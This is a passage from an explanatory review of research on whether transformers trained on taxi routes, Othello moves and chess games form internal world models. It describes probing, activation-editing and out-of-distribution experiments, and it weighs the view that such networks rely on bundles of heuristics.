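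The 6,400 citywide trips that Vafa and colleagues used to draw the network's map have a median distance of 32 moves, compared with 9 in ordinary rides. On trips like these, which Beckmann and colleagues call the *stress test*, 5.4% of positions are both deep in the ride and far from the goal. These positions account for 57% of the cases in which the taxi leaves the streets.

Distance from the goal seems to matter in itself. When the researchers kept a ride's moves the same and replaced a nearby destination with a distant one, the position signal weakened in 86.5% of cases. They don't know why. After the swap, the moves already taken are also less probable as a route to the new destination, so distance may not be the whole cause.

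Even when the position reading goes wrong, the network often makes a legal move, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. Beckmann and colleagues call this *affordance packing*. In a town with four streets each way, the four inner intersections would all allow north, south, east and west. If their directions were similar, a network that confused two of them would still choose a legal move. In the taxi network, 91.4% of intersections have a direction closer to the average for their own set of legal moves than to the average for any other set.

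Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found the same grouping in a network they trained on random walks through four-by-four grids. In its late layers, the inner intersections merged into one cluster, while each corner had its own.

If the network loses its place but still makes a legal move, it also has time to recover. During stress rides, the wrong intersection had the strongest reading at 1.5% of steps, and the network corrected about two-thirds of these errors within five moves. The look-back window helps because earlier position records may still be right.

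When the network does make an illegal move, Beckmann and colleagues sort the failure into one of four types:

- In a *silent slip*, the true intersection still has the strongest reading, but other active intersections favour a move that is legal for them and illegal for the taxi.
- In a *fatal slip*, the strongest reading belongs to a wrong intersection whose direction overlaps with the true one.
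- In *full corruption*, a wrong intersection with little or no such overlap wins.
- In a *give-up slip*, a signal to end the ride is active, and the position signal is unusually noisy.

| Failure type | Stress test | Detours | Compression test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent slip | 23.9% | 9.0% | 21.7% |
| Fatal slip | 24.7% | 32.7% | 24.9% |
| Full corruption | 28.7% | 49.0% | 39.4% |
| Give-up slip | 16.2% | 9.2% | 13.7% |

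Most of the remaining 6.5% of stress failures came when the program randomly drew a move that the network had given a very low probability.

The label "silent slip" explains less than it seems to. A case qualifies if the illegal move would be legal at any of the other intersections among the 13 strongest readings. A random intersection allows the move 32% of the time, so a dozen random ones would nearly always include a match. The better evidence is that the most active wrong intersection allows the move in 55% of these cases.

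The researchers also produced such failures on purpose. They took 400 positions late in rides where the network was working normally and pushed its activations towards a wrong intersection that was already slightly active. At the strongest setting, the network's top choice became illegal in 48% of cases, and all of those moves were legal at the intersection they had pushed towards. Pushes in random directions made the top choice illegal in 12% of cases. The researchers could also make illegal moves less likely in all four types by strengthening the true signal or removing the noise around it.

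### What the compression test measured

The random-walk network's low compression score seems to mean that the network often doesn't recognize when two histories end in the same place.

Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of histories, 94 of which failed the test. In all 146 pairs, the network's activations represented the right intersection after both histories. The disagreement arose later, during the long continuations that the test uses to compare the two histories. About 28% of the continuations the researchers sampled ran off the streets.

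They then took 60 pairs of 12-move histories and changed only the destination. The histories stayed the same, and the network placed the taxi correctly after both of them in 419 of 420 cases. Yet the score depended almost entirely on how far away the goal was:

| Distance to goal (moves) | Illegal moves per 1,000 | Compression score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| 12–20 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| 31–45 | 1.18 | 0.70 |
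| 46–60 | 4.45 | 0.40 |
| 61–99 | 9.18 | 0.17 |

The results for near destinations are the strongest part of the reply to Vafa and colleagues. If the taxi model failed to treat the two histories as equivalent, it should fail for near destinations too, but it passed nearly every time when the goal was fewer than 12 moves away. Its overall score is low mostly because long continuations are difficult.

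Results from smaller networks complicate the explanation a little. A random-walk network with vectors of 384 numbers lost its place about a third as often under stress as the large one, but its compression score was nearly the same (0.523 against 0.524). If the compression test measured only localization errors, the smaller network should have scored higher. Small differences in probability near the threshold might account for some of the smaller network's failures.

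### How much does localization explain?

If the random-walk network fails because its position signal is too weak, strengthening the signal should fix the failures. Beckmann and colleagues tried this by adding the direction of the taxi's true intersection after every move.

| Test | Without help | With position reinforced | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress rides that stay on the streets | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
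| Detour rides completed | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The edit repairs most of the stress failures but leaves three-quarters of the detour failures, even though the researchers kept supplying the right answer from outside the model. In a larger detour test without this help, 25.6% of rides ended in an illegal move and 10.7% stopped in the wrong place. Removing every illegal move could have raised success to nearly 90%, and the edit achieved about a third of that gain.

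That result is compatible with a localization problem that the edit only partly fixes. The edit adds a fixed amount to the true signal but leaves the noise in place, and detours put the taxi in difficult positions much more often than stress rides do. Clearing the noise just before an illegal move made such moves less likely. But streets missing or misplaced in the model's map of some parts of the city could also explain some of the remaining failures, and the street tests are not accurate enough to rule this out.

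Beckmann and colleagues also examined how detours affect the network's position signal. A single forced move caused no distinct drop, but the signal weakened as forced moves accumulated, because they produced long, improbable routes that stayed far from the goal. This fits the original detour test, where the random-walk network failed often only at the highest detour rate.

As of early October 2026, Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The random-slip control in their original paper does not answer the objection, because it did not cover a network that continues from the wrong place. The preprint's code is public. The preprint also discloses the use of language models throughout the work, including for experiment design and coding, which makes independent replication more valuable.

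Both groups can be right about the random-walk network, because Vafa and colleagues define recovery by outputs alone. But they also conclude that the network's internal map is incoherent, and that now looks wrong for the intersections and doubtful for the streets.

### The other two networks do have poor maps

The defence does not apply to the networks trained on shortest paths and noisy shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measures to these networks and to two smaller random-walk networks from other researchers, one of which had also learned to predict its own next internal state.

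| Network | Intersections read reliably | Teleportation works | Street probe | All legal moves right | Compass error | Detours completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 18.1% | 25.8° | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 22.3% | 23.2° | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 99.4% | 18.1° | 63.1% |
| Random walks, smaller | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 96.9% | 17.3° | 77.5% |
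| Smaller, also predicts next state | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 17.6° | 78.5% |

The first two columns of results give the share of intersections that pass each test. An intersection passes the first if the reading is correct on at least 90% of visits, and the second if teleportation succeeds in more than half of the scenes. The detour column uses the hardest setting, a 75% chance of an adversarial detour at each move.

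The two networks trained on efficient routes represent direction adequately but keep only a patchy record of where the taxi is. That would explain why they do well on familiar trips and fail almost at once when someone pushes the taxi off its route. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still holds for these two networks.

These results seem to contradict the two networks' older probe scores of 91% and 92%, partly because the older scores are averages over positions in rides, so busy intersections dominate them. Suppose a fifth of the intersections carried 80% of the traffic, and a probe were 99% accurate at those and 60% accurate at the rest. Its average would be 91%, but only a fifth of the intersections would pass a 90% threshold.

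Measured accuracy also depends on how the position is read. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path network, a trained probe read the position with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for the nearest-average method. That network therefore contains a good deal of information about position, more than the 12.7% figure alone suggests. But it makes limited use of what the probe finds. Teleportation along the probe's directions worked in 20.5% of scenes, compared with 35.5% for the averages and 2.5% with no edit. The probes were also much less accurate at reading the current position at intersections left out of their training, with 50.3% accuracy for the shortest-path network and 33.2% for the noisy one.

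Baumgartner and colleagues saw a similar divide in their small grids, where each sequence used a new grid with new place names and the network had to work out the layout as it went. They erased the activations at past direction words, such as "north", at different layers to see where the network stopped depending on them. In the network trained on random walks, performance on longer loops rose from near zero to 100% when they erased at layer 8 or later instead of at earlier layers, so by then the network had stored the position elsewhere. The networks trained to give shortest paths depended on the direction words through all 12 layers. Further training on random walks made one of these networks more flexible but did not remove that dependence.

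### Legal moves come first, position later

Beckmann and colleagues also trained a smaller random-walk network and measured it as it learned. They did this only once, so the exact timing may differ in other networks.

| Training updates | All legal moves right | Compass error | Intersections read reliably | Street probe | Detours completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 39% | 32.9° | 3.8% | 12.3% | 0% |
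| 1,500 | 87% | 24.6° | 8.8% | 20.5% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 19.4° | 71.1% | 59.4% | 29% |
| 45,000 | 99% | 19.1° | 97.6% | 74.9% | 60% |
| 300,000 | 99% | 18.3° | 99.6% | 82.6% | 77% |

The network first learned to group intersections by their legal moves and to tell roughly which direction the goal was in, and it learned to distinguish the intersections within each group later. After 1,500 updates it was close to a bundle of heuristics, since it could identify legal turns well but could barely identify which intersection it was at.

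Between 10,000 and 300,000 updates, the score for legal moves hardly changed, while the share of completed detours rose from 29% to 77%. This supports the complaint by Vafa and colleagues that legality is too easy a test. Longer training may also help explain why the smaller networks in the comparison handle detours better than the large one. The smaller networks went through their training rides six times, and the large network did so once.

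## How does a model trained on Othello games work out the board?

In Othello, one move can change the owner of many squares. A network that predicts legal moves has to keep track of all 64 squares, but the list of moves doesn't include who owns them. Researchers have traced parts of this calculation to single neurons, so they can use Othello to study both whether a network keeps a record of the board and how it computes that record.

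Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, and Black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. In these studies, letters name the rows from top to bottom and numbers name the columns. If White holds B4 and C4 and Black holds D4, Black can play A4, which turns B4 and C4 black.

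### Moves in, legal moves out

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained eight-layer transformers, called Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. There are 60 tokens, one for each square a player can fill. The network is never given a board or the rules, and nothing in its starting weights indicates that C4 is next to B4.

One version trained on 20 million synthetic games, in which both players chose legal moves at random. Another trained on about 112,000 games from human championships. On games not used in training, the synthetic network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time and the championship network's 5.17% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

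Li and colleagues checked whether the network had memorised games by training another one without any game that opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate rose only to 0.02%, so the network can't just be reproducing memorised games. It could still be relying on local rules, because rules learned from the other three openings would work just as well after C5.

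### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer. A more powerful, nonlinear probe got only 1.7% wrong at its best layer in the network trained on synthetic games. The same kind of probe got more than 25% wrong on an untrained network, so the probe's power alone can't explain its accuracy. Training must have made the board much easier to recover from the network's activations.

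The researchers then edited the activations to see whether the network uses this information. They chose one square to change, for example from white to black, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output changed to the new colour. They repeated the edit at five successive layers because later layers otherwise tended to restore the original board. They then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move and each missing legal move as an error.

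Scored against the altered board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. In a second set of 1,000 cases, the altered boards were ones that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network uses its record of the board, because no remembered game could have supplied the right moves for an impossible position. However, each edit changed only one square, so the result doesn't show that the network could handle changes to many squares at once.

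### Why "mine" and "yours" work better than "black" and "white"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The need for a nonlinear probe had suggested that the network stores the board in a more complicated form, but the earlier probes were trained to predict each disc's colour instead.

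| Probe | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear, for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

Algebra explains the difference. Let *m* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") and −1 if it belongs to the opponent ("yours"), and let *t* be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black when *m* and *t* have the same sign. A linear probe that takes *m* and *t* as inputs computes a score *am* + *bt* + *c*, which must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases score *a* + *b* + *c* and −*a* − *b* + *c*, and the two white cases score *a* − *b* + *c* and −*a* + *b* + *c*. Each pair adds up to 2*c*. No linear probe can get all four cases right, because 2*c* would have to be both positive and negative.

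The 75% figure fits this explanation. On average over a game, about half of the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would score about 75%.

Recording discs as mine or yours also suits the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players, so the network can use one set of calculations for both. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) that attend only to the current player's moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's.

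Editing became simpler too. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the earlier method. Adding the "empty" direction, which erases a disc, left an average of 0.02. The network also marks the discs that the latest move flipped. Removing that mark from one flipped disc cut the average error from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against a board where that disc had kept its old colour.

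Othello-GPT is a small network built for one game, so other designs might not have learned the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. All seven learned to play and had very similar features for the board, which could be matched without labelled examples with up to 99% accuracy. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier work. Their study does show that the result doesn't depend on one design, but similar features could also arise from shared statistics, such as which squares players tend to fill one after another. The editing experiments are better evidence that a network uses its board.

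### Championship games and random games

Vafa and colleagues gave the two original networks the same tests as the taxi models. In Othello the state is the board, so the compression test compares openings that lead to the same position. The detour columns below show the share of games each network finished legally when the researchers chose replacement moves at random.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
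|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The synthetic network comes very close to recovering the game, even by this strict standard. It does much better on compression than the random-walk taxi network, which scores 0.50. One likely reason is that random Othello games usually fill most of the board, so late positions were common in training, unlike long taxi rides still far from their destination.

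The championship network fails all the tests. Part of its low distinction score may come from its tendency to predict good moves, just as a tendency to predict short routes lowers a taxi network's score. The compression test also used openings from random games, which would be unlike the expert games the network was trained on.

Without detours, both networks finished every game legally. This is odd for the championship network, because if 5.17% of its moves were illegal and the errors were independent, it would finish only about 4% of 60-move games legally. The likely explanation is that every game starts from the same board. A network that always plays its top move would repeat a single game unless the researchers varied the opening, and that game probably follows a familiar line. At a 10% detour rate, the network finished 5% of its games legally, close to the 4% expected from its ordinary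 errors. The detours may therefore have only pushed it off the familiar line, without revealing any special weakness in handling surprises.

Vafa and colleagues say that the older tests show the two networks performing similarly. That is hard to reconcile with the original figures, in which the championship network made illegal moves about 500 times as often as the synthetic one. The best nonlinear probe got 9.4% of squares wrong in the championship network and 1.7% in the synthetic one.

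The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of random play, because the synthetic network was trained on nearly 180 times as many games. And random training games prepare a network better for detours, as random walks did in the taxi study.

### One rule and its mistakes

The synthetic network therefore represents the board accurately and uses that representation to choose moves. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes many early circuits that together compute the board and many later circuits that use it. In 2024, a research team investigated what those circuits do and concluded that the network had probably learned a bundle of heuristics.

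The clearest example is a rule about the top edge of the board. A case study from that project, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces it through the first two layers:

- If a player has just filled A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".

The rule makes sense because the model next predicts the other player's move. If Black plays A4 and captures the discs on B4 and C4 down the column, those discs now belong to Black. White moves next, and from White's side they are "yours".

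One neuron in the second layer applies the rule by pushing the record of all three squares towards "yours". A first-layer neuron helps to switch it on when A4 is the latest move. Another first-layer neuron fires if nobody has played B4, which switches the rule off. If someone has played B4, attention heads bring in that information and stop this neuron from firing.

The rule does not depend on who owned the discs before the move, and the move at A4 might have captured discs along the top row or a diagonal instead. In 13 of the 50 games in the study, B4 or C4 did not become "yours" when a player filled A4. In six of those games, one of the two squares was empty, and the neuron correctly did not fire. In the other seven, both squares were occupied but at least one was "mine", and the neuron fired anyway.

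Later layers corrected all seven mistakes. A probe decoded the right owner by the second layer in one game, by the fourth in four games and by the fifth in the other two. The network reached the right board even though one of its rules had favored the wrong answer.

This rule covers one part of the board and explains only part of what happens there. In the game where the researcher found it, it accounted for 20–25% of the change in the network's record of C4. Two other neurons, which also push squares below A4 towards "yours", contributed much of the rest. The idea that the network computes the whole board from rules like this is an extrapolation.

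### Neurons that detect legal moves

The team found more regular rules in the later layers, where the network turns the board into legal moves. A move is legal if at least one suitable line of discs is present. For A4, the line can run down the column, trapping one to six discs, or along the row or a diagonal. This gives 16 possible patterns, and other squares have 15 to 18.

The researchers found 610 neurons that detect patterns like these with F1 scores above 0.99 on 60,000 boards. The F1 score combines the share of real cases that a detector catches with the share of its detections that are right, and a perfect score is 1. Each neuron responds to a group of patterns that all make the same move legal, and fires when any of them is present. Such neurons in the fifth to seventh layers covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns on the board. Lowering the F1 threshold to 0.9 and including neurons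 from all layers raised coverage to 90.6%.

Coverage may be higher than these figures suggest. A direct count gives 1,036 patterns only if it includes 76 for moves onto the four centre squares, where no move is possible because they are occupied from the start. If the team calculated its percentages out of 1,036, the looser figure becomes about 98% when calculated out of the 960 patterns that can occur.

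The team then switched off pattern neurons to test whether they affect the model's predictions. In the fourth to seventh layers, this lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5% on average, but it had almost no effect on other moves (0.03%). In the last layer, switching off a pattern neuron raised the move's probability by 15% on average, so those neurons normally lower the probability of legal moves. The team suspects that they even out the probabilities of legal moves, because every legal move was equally likely in the training games.

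In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules by trying to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. The trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer well. When the researchers replaced well-predicted neurons throughout most of the network with the trees' outputs, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Its accuracy dropped sharply when they replaced the same neurons with their average activity.

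In another test, switching off only the neurons linked to one pattern cut a move's probability by at least nine-tenths in 34% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 8% where a different pattern did. These figures cover the 48 squares outside the middle of the board. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe, but other parts of the network must contribute, because the move usually kept more than a tenth of its probability.

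A thesis by Zhang shows that how much of the network appears to follow simple rules depends on how researchers divide it up. Zhang split the network's computation into many rarely active features rather than into neurons. The share of features that almost perfectly matched a simple rule fell from 58.1% in the first layer to 1.8% in the sixth, where Singh and colleagues found many neurons that follow rules. The two studies also used different standards for a match, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

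### Shortcuts based on the stage of the game

Some neurons, which the 2024 team called clock neurons, respond more to the number of moves played than to the moves themselves. A corner can't be a legal move in the first few turns and is much more likely to be legal near the end, so the move number helps predict legal moves even without any information about the board.

The network may take other shortcuts late in the game. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the network first got every square right with the layer where it first got every legal move right. From about move 30, it often got the moves right at an earlier layer than the board. When few empty squares are left, most of them are legal moves, so a rough check of whether a square is empty and what surrounds it may be enough.

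The network still uses its record of the board at that stage. Editing that record after move 30 changed the predicted moves as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network seems to combine the shortcuts with this record, which may refine an early guess.

### Do single neurons carry the rules?

The case for a bundle of heuristics depends partly on being able to identify the rules. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) tested this for neurons that seemed to flip discs. Each rule described a line of discs, its direction and the disc at its far end. For each move, Maar left the neurons that matched a rule that applied then unchanged and set all the others to their average activity. If the unchanged neurons are responsible for the flipping, the network should still flip the right discs.

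In the early layers, it did no better than when Maar set every neuron to its average. It did better only in the later layers, where so many neurons matched a rule that many stayed on. Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that single neurons carry the rules. He tested only one narrow kind of rule, with a loose standard for what counted as a match, and he could not rule out a mistake in his code. The rules might also be spread over several neurons, which would count against the method more than against the heuristics.

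Maar also found a process that looks less like a list of special cases. Many attention heads copy each square's owner from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. In one example, the network's record after move 18 had the wrong colour for D3. At move 19, the heads corrected the error using information from move 16, when D3 had last changed colour. A simplified version of this process matched the real attention layers on 82% of occupied squares. The same principle applies across the board, although different heads handle different regions.

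### Heuristics, or an algorithm run in parallel?

Othello-GPT shows that a board representation can be accurate and guide a network's moves even though the network computes it partly with rules that are sometimes wrong. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model sets no conditions on how the network computes the board. Finding heuristics inside a network is therefore not enough to show that it lacks a world model.

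Other researchers replied to the 2024 team that the "heuristics" might be what an algorithm looks like in a transformer. A person would update the board after each move, which takes up to 60 steps, each depending on the one before. As Nanda and colleagues point out, a transformer would need as many layers as moves to do this, and Othello-GPT has eight. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed about earlier moves, so the model can never start from the finished board of the previous move. It has to work with provisional boards, and a good way to do so may be to apply rules that are usually right and then correct the errors.

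On this view, looking at one neuron at a time hides the algorithm. An electronic circuit that adds two numbers is made of many small parts that each do a simple logical operation, and none of these operations looks like addition. Someone watching a processor run a program that lists legal Othello moves would also see a long series of local checks.

The reply is convincing for the later layers. The rule for legal moves is a list of patterns, any one of which makes a move legal, so a network that detects all 960 of them has the complete rule. The reply is less convincing for the rule about A4, which gave the wrong answer in seven of 50 games. Other parts of the network have to correct those mistakes, whereas the parts of an adding circuit don't need to correct each other.

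Computer scientists distinguish a systematic circuit from an arbitrary one by whether a short program can generate all of its parts. For Othello-GPT, a researcher could try to write one template that generates the rules for every square and direction, then replace the network's neurons with those rules. If the network still tracked the board, it would have learned an algorithm in parallel form. If the template needed a growing list of exceptions for particular squares, the network would be closer to a bundle of heuristics.

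The 2024 team reported that the A4 rule does not carry over when shifted to other parts of the board, which is evidence for heuristics. But A4 is on the edge, where captures work differently from the middle, so squares symmetric to A4 would be a fairer comparison. The starting position's symmetry makes D1, E8 and H5 exact counterparts of A4, and the four squares are equivalent in random games. If the network has the A4 rule but no equivalent for the other three, it probably learned its rules one at a time.

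The network's errors could also help show whether it runs an algorithm or relies on a bundle of heuristics. If it runs an algorithm but has too few layers to complete it, it should make more mistakes on squares whose discs have been flipped many times, wherever they are on the board. If it relies on heuristics, it should fail on particular combinations of discs that were too rare in training for it to learn a correction. Training deeper networks on the same games would be another check, because rules that exist only to save steps should become less common as layers are added.

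## Do chess models keep to the rules in positions they have never seen?

In Othello, the network trained on championship games did much worse than the one trained on random games, but it also had far fewer games to learn from. Chess allows a fairer test of human games as training data, because players have uploaded billions of them. Its rules are also harder, because six kinds of piece move in different ways and a normally legal move becomes illegal if it exposes the mover's own king to capture.

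### Learning chess from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers to predict the next character in the text of 16 million games from Lichess, an online chess server. The 8-layer network made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the 16-layer network 99.8%. They can't have done this by repeating old games, because in a sample of 100 of their games, none matched a training game beyond the tenth turn.

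Linear probes on the larger network identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for an untrained network. *99.2% square accuracy is consistent with 50% position accuracy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes the fair objection that a probe can get nearly every square right and still get many whole boards wrong. A board has 64 squares, so if errors were independent, 99.6% accuracy per square would mean only about 77% of boards were entirely correct. The true share is probably higher, because one misplaced piece makes two squares wrong.

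Karvonen also edited the network's internal representation of the board. In each of 5,000 positions, he found a piece that the network was about to move, subtracted the direction representing that piece from the activations, and sampled five new moves. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%.

The edit changed what other pieces could do. Suppressing moves by the deleted piece would alone have raised this score, but only 85.4% of the moves after the edit were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% were legal only because the piece was gone. These moves went to or through the empty square. The edit also made the network's record of nearby pawns less clear, which may explain some of the remaining illegal moves.

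### When bad play predicts more bad play

Human players vary widely in strength, and a good predictor of their games should take that into account. Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish games by weaker players (Elo ratings below 1550) from games by stronger players (above 2050). The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network and 69.3% of the time on an untrained one.

He then had the networks play 5,000 games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a leading chess program. When each game began with 20 random moves, the larger network's win rate fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. This looks like a brittle world model failing on unfamiliar boards, since random openings do not reduce the stronger player's advantage when both players are ordinary chess programs. *99.2% square accuracy is consistent with 50% position accuracy* reports a control in which a stronger setting of Stockfish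 scored 81.2% against the weakest one, both with and without 20 random moves.

Karvonen proposed another explanation, which is that the network sees 20 terrible moves and correctly predicts that more will follow. If *k* is the players' skill, an ideal predictor would compute

*P*(move | history) = Σₖ *P*(move | board, *k*) × *P*(*k* | history).

A predictor could track the board perfectly and still play badly because it expects the player to be weak. Suppose half of all players are strong and find the best move 60% of the time, and the other half are weak and find it 20% of the time. With no other information, the predictor should give the best move a probability of 40%. If the player has already made a blunder that weak players make ten times as often as strong ones, the probability falls to about 24%. After a second such blunder it is about 20%, the same as for a player known to be weak.

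To test this, Karvonen averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. The difference is a "skill" direction, and adding it to the activations should make the network predict strong play again.

| Network and edit | Win rate, normal start | Win rate, after 20 random moves |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 69.6% | 16.7% |
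| 16 layers, skill added | 72.3% | 43.2% |
| 16 layers, skill subtracted | 11.9% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 49.6% | 15.7% |
| 8 layers, skill added | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| 8 layers, skill subtracted | 5.5% | 3.6% |

The edit that added skill recovered about half of the loss in both networks but made little difference in games from the normal start. One would expect this if the random moves had lowered the network's estimate of the players' skill. The skill probe also classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as weak play. The other half of the loss may reflect real difficulty with strange positions, or the edit may be too crude to restore everything. Karvonen tried several strengths and layers and reported the best results, so the recovery may also be slightly overstated.

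Imitation of weak players can explain why a network makes bad moves, but it cannot explain illegal ones, because Lichess does not accept illegal moves and the training games therefore contain none. How often a network's moves are legal is thus better evidence of whether it has learned the rules than how often it wins.

### A network that sees the board

*Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) studies a 270-million-parameter transformer that reads a text description of the current position and outputs one move. The model doesn't have to infer where the pieces are, and earlier blunders can't mislead it because they aren't in its input. It was trained on Stockfish's preferred moves in about 525 million positions rather than on human players' moves, so it had no weak play to imitate.

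Before training, the researchers removed every position with more pieces of one kind than a player starts with, such as three white queens, and every position where a player has two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece. They then used these kinds of position as unfamiliar tests, along with shuffled starting positions and artificial boards with one king on each side, two to four white rooks and three to 15 white knights.

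| Positions | Legal | Engine's best move | In engine's top 3 | In engine's top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% | 96.9% |
| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% | 94.2% |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% | 92.9% |
| Extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% | 43.1% |
| Bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% | 88.8% |
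| Other shuffled starts | 97.0% | 22.8% | 49.9% | 84.6% |
| Knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 13.8% |

The network keeps to the rules well. It chooses from 1,968 possible moves without a filter for illegal ones, and only about 30 of them are legal in a typical position. A table of memorised positions could not produce legal moves on boards with 15 knights, so the network must have learned how a knight moves in a form that it can apply to many knights at once.

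All four of the network's illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles involved a *pinned* piece, one that may not move away because it shields its own king from attack. The set contained 342 positions with a pin, so the network usually handled pins correctly. How it does so is unclear. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* examines an earlier network whose design Mészáros and colleagues reproduced. A linear probe could identify pins in that network. Edits along the probe's direction changed the network's estimate of the position's value but rarely changed its recommended move. Edits along a control direction, for a king and an enemy piece merely standing in line, had a larger effect.

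### Legal moves and good moves

Mészáros and colleagues use the term *strategy adaptation* for finding good moves, not just legal ones, in unfamiliar positions. Their scores for it are harder to interpret than their scores for legality. The puzzles give the clearest comparison because each has one move that is much better than the rest. Agreement with Stockfish on these fell only from 70.5% to 67.7%.

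The 2% score on the boards with many knights is much worse, but the scoring may be part of the problem. White has an overwhelming advantage on these boards, so many moves probably win, and the network gets no credit for a winning move that Stockfish ranks lower. Still, a board with nine knights and three rooks has roughly 80 legal moves. A random legal move would be in Stockfish's top ten about 12% of the time, and the network's move was in the top ten 13.8% of the time. The network seems to have learned how the pieces move but not much about which move to choose.

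High scores can also mislead. At the start of a game, only pawns and knights can move, so there are at most 20 legal moves. If pawns nearly always advance two squares, 12 plausible moves remain, and a random choice among them would be in the top ten 83% of the time.

Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns so that players cannot rely on memorised openings. The network mostly played standard openings anyway, in positions that needed different moves. In 959 shuffled starting positions, it advanced the pawn in the c or d column (the third or fourth from White's left) by two squares 695 times. Stockfish did so 267 times and varied its moves more, depending on where the pieces stood.

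Whole games show how this hurts the network's play. The researchers entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. They also had it play Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. Ordinary Stockfish can't play for that goal, so the Horde opponents were versions of a related program that can.

| Game | Legal moves | Tournament score | Place among six players | Lichess rating |
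|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.92% | 61% | 3rd | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | 36% | 5th | 1571 |
| Horde | 95.96% | 15% | 6th | 1178 |

The network played legal moves about as often in Chess960 as in standard chess, but its score was 25 points lower. Its Lichess ratings for the two games are nearly equal, perhaps because human opponents can't use their memorised openings in Chess960 either. But Lichess rates each variant separately, and the network faced very different opponents in the two games, so the tournaments are better evidence.

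Horde is a harsher test than it needs to be, because the network's input doesn't indicate that the goal has changed. The network still won 45 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. It could have won as Black without understanding the new goal, because capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess, and the same habit can lead to a win in Horde.

### An opponent that looks for mistakes

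All of these tests draw positions from a collection and count errors, so they can miss rare failures. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for failures directly. They call a predictor *sound* if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence that allows another move, so one counterexample shows that a predictor is not sound.

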